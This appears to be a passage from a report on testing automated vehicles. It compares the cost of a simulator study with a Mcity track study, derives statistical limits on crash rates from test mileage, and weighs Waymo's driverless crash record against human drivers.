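These rates don't reflect the full cost of the site. WardsAuto described Mcity as a $10 million track when it opened, and UMTRI's *Simulation* mentions a $5.1 million federal grant for the digital systems behind its virtual traffic. The grant benefits outside researchers. Michigan Engineering (2024) reports that Mcity's virtual copy of the track is free to use, and that they can control real vehicles and traffic signals on the site remotely over a 5G link.

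Simulator budgets can hide costs in the same way. The company Moog donated the University at Buffalo's motion platform, according to the university's *High-fidelity Motion-based Driving Simulator*. Some prices are available only on request, including the price of miniSim, a simulator that the University of Iowa has supplied to about 70 sites, according to its *Driving Simulators for Research, Development and Clinical Applications*. None of these price lists covers licensing a commercial traffic simulator, building a virtual road or paying participants, so any full budget has to include some assumptions.

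### One study, two budgets

Suppose a university wants to see how 30 people react when a car cuts in front of them at 50 km/h on a city street with two other cars nearby. The budgets below rest on these assumptions:

- Each session lasts an hour including breaks, and the team can fit in six participants a day. Five test days and one rehearsal day are needed in either setting.
- In the simulator, the university rents FORUM8's cab for a month and connects it to SUMO, which is free. The cab's software is assumed to accept SUMO's vehicles.
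- Building the road and traffic and connecting the simulators takes 160 hours.
- On the track, the university pays Mcity's member rates for four cars. Professionals drive the three surrounding cars, and a safety driver sits beside the participant. Installing the instruments takes 40 hours.
- All skilled work costs $85 an hour, the rate for a Mcity technician. Working days last eight hours.
- Each participant receives $50.

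| | Simulator | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Hire of the simulator or the track | $9,090 | $27,036 |
| Four cars | – | $22,032 |
| Three drivers and a safety driver | – | $16,320 |
| Building the road and traffic | $13,600 | – |
| Installing the instruments | – | $3,400 |
| One researcher for six days | $4,080 | $4,080 |
| Participants | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| **Total** | **$28,270** | **$74,368** |

The track study costs about 2.6 times as much. Shipping, travel, insurance and data analysis would cost extra. A company paying Mcity's non-member rates would need about $138,000 for the track study if its other costs stayed the same.

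Building the road and traffic is the largest and least certain item in the simulator budget. If it took 700 hours instead of 160, the two studies would cost about the same. A team writing its own interface for the first time could conceivably need that long, given the trouble earlier groups had with lane matching and junctions. A second study on the same virtual road would avoid most of this cost.

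The cost gap widens as the study grows. An extra day with six participants costs $11,878 on the track and $980 in the simulator if it falls within the rental month. A study with 90 participants, about as many as the Milan roundabout experiment would have needed, would cost about $193,000 on the track and about $38,000 in the simulator.

Replacing three cars and their drivers with virtual traffic on the track would save $28,764 with the original 30 participants, but building that traffic would add $13,600. A participant could not see virtual cars through an ordinary windscreen, so this saving applies mainly when software drives the test car.

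### Why real time limits a study to common events

Even a cheap simulator has to run in real time when people are driving. If 30 people each drive for an hour at 100 km/h, they cover 3,000 km in total, which is enough to study how they react. If each person meets ten cut-ins, the researchers observe 300 reactions. If each person's average reaction time is calculated and these averages have a standard deviation of half a second, the study can estimate the overall average to within about 0.2 seconds.

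Crash rates are another matter. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of driving N miles without one is e^(−rN). Researchers who see no crash can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

e^(−rN) = 0.05

which gives rN = 3.0, or

r = 3/N

The 3,000 km driven in the simulator equal 1,864 miles. A study with no crashes over that distance only shows that the crash rate is probably below 3/1,864 per mile, or one crash every 621 miles. Liu and colleagues give the average for human drivers in Michigan as 3 crashes per million miles, or one every 333,000 miles. The true rate for a study without a crash could therefore still be more than 500 times the Michigan average.

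Participants would have to drive a million miles without a crash to bring the limit down to that average. At 100 km/h, this would take 16,000 hours, or more than ten years at six one-hour drives a day. Even then, the result might not apply to real roads, because people in a simulator know they cannot get hurt.

Testing on tracks also produces too few miles to show that an automated vehicle crashes no more often than human drivers. Ann Arbor SPARK (2026) reports that the American Center for Mobility logged 5,596 test hours in 2025. If one car had driven at 30 mph for all those hours without a crash, it would have covered about 168,000 miles, and the upper confidence limit on its crash rate would still be six times the human average.

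A short test can expose very poor software. In a simulation of Mcity, Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware.Universe crashed 3 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human average. At that rate, it would crash five or six times in 1,864 miles.

When software does the driving, simulations can run day and night, as in the CarMaker and Vissim tests at Graz. Liu and colleagues saved more time by making other cars' dangerous moves more common and then correcting the crash rate for this. For example, if a simulated driver runs a red light 1,000 times as often as in normal traffic, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The correction would not work with human participants because they would soon drive more cautiously.

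### Fatal crashes and Waymo's road record

Fatal crashes are so rare that even driving on public roads provides little evidence about their rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The rule above gives a rough answer. The table uses a human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round figure close to the US average. It shows how far a fleet would have to drive to demonstrate, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is lower.

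| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |

In 2016 no driverless fleet had driven close to these distances. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. At a rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 2.7 fatal crashes over that distance, with a 7% chance of having none. Even a record of no fatal crashes would therefore fall just short of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that Waymo's cars have a lower rate. Waymo considers the mileage too small to test fatal crashes separately, so it groups them with serious-injury crashes.

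The evidence is strong for more common crashes. The table compares Waymo's cars with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate and are calculated from the reductions Waymo publishes.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
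| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The last row is based on only about three crashes, but chance cannot explain so large a difference. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be 85% below the figure for human drivers.

Waymo raises its estimate of human drivers' injury crashes to account for the 32% that people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injuries of any kind would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the figure for serious injuries, so it may understate its advantage there.

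*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study by the US road safety institute IIHS, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

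These results apply to the roads and conditions the cars drove in. Waymo leaves motorways out of the comparison, and the cities where it operates get hardly any snow. Analysts also point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

The total also combines many versions of the software. Dividing it by version would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison, so the road record cannot show whether the next version will be as safe as the last. Waymo uses other tests to decide whether to release a version, then uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

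A study with human drivers could also help explain Waymo's rear-end crashes. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common for Waymo than for human drivers, but rear-end crashes were only 48% less common. The published categories do not show which car hit which. If human drivers often run into the back of a Waymo, researchers could use a coupled simulation to study how people follow an automated car that brakes for something they cannot see. Thirty participants might be enough to show which of two braking styles gives following drivers more time to react, but not how many crashes the better style would prevent.
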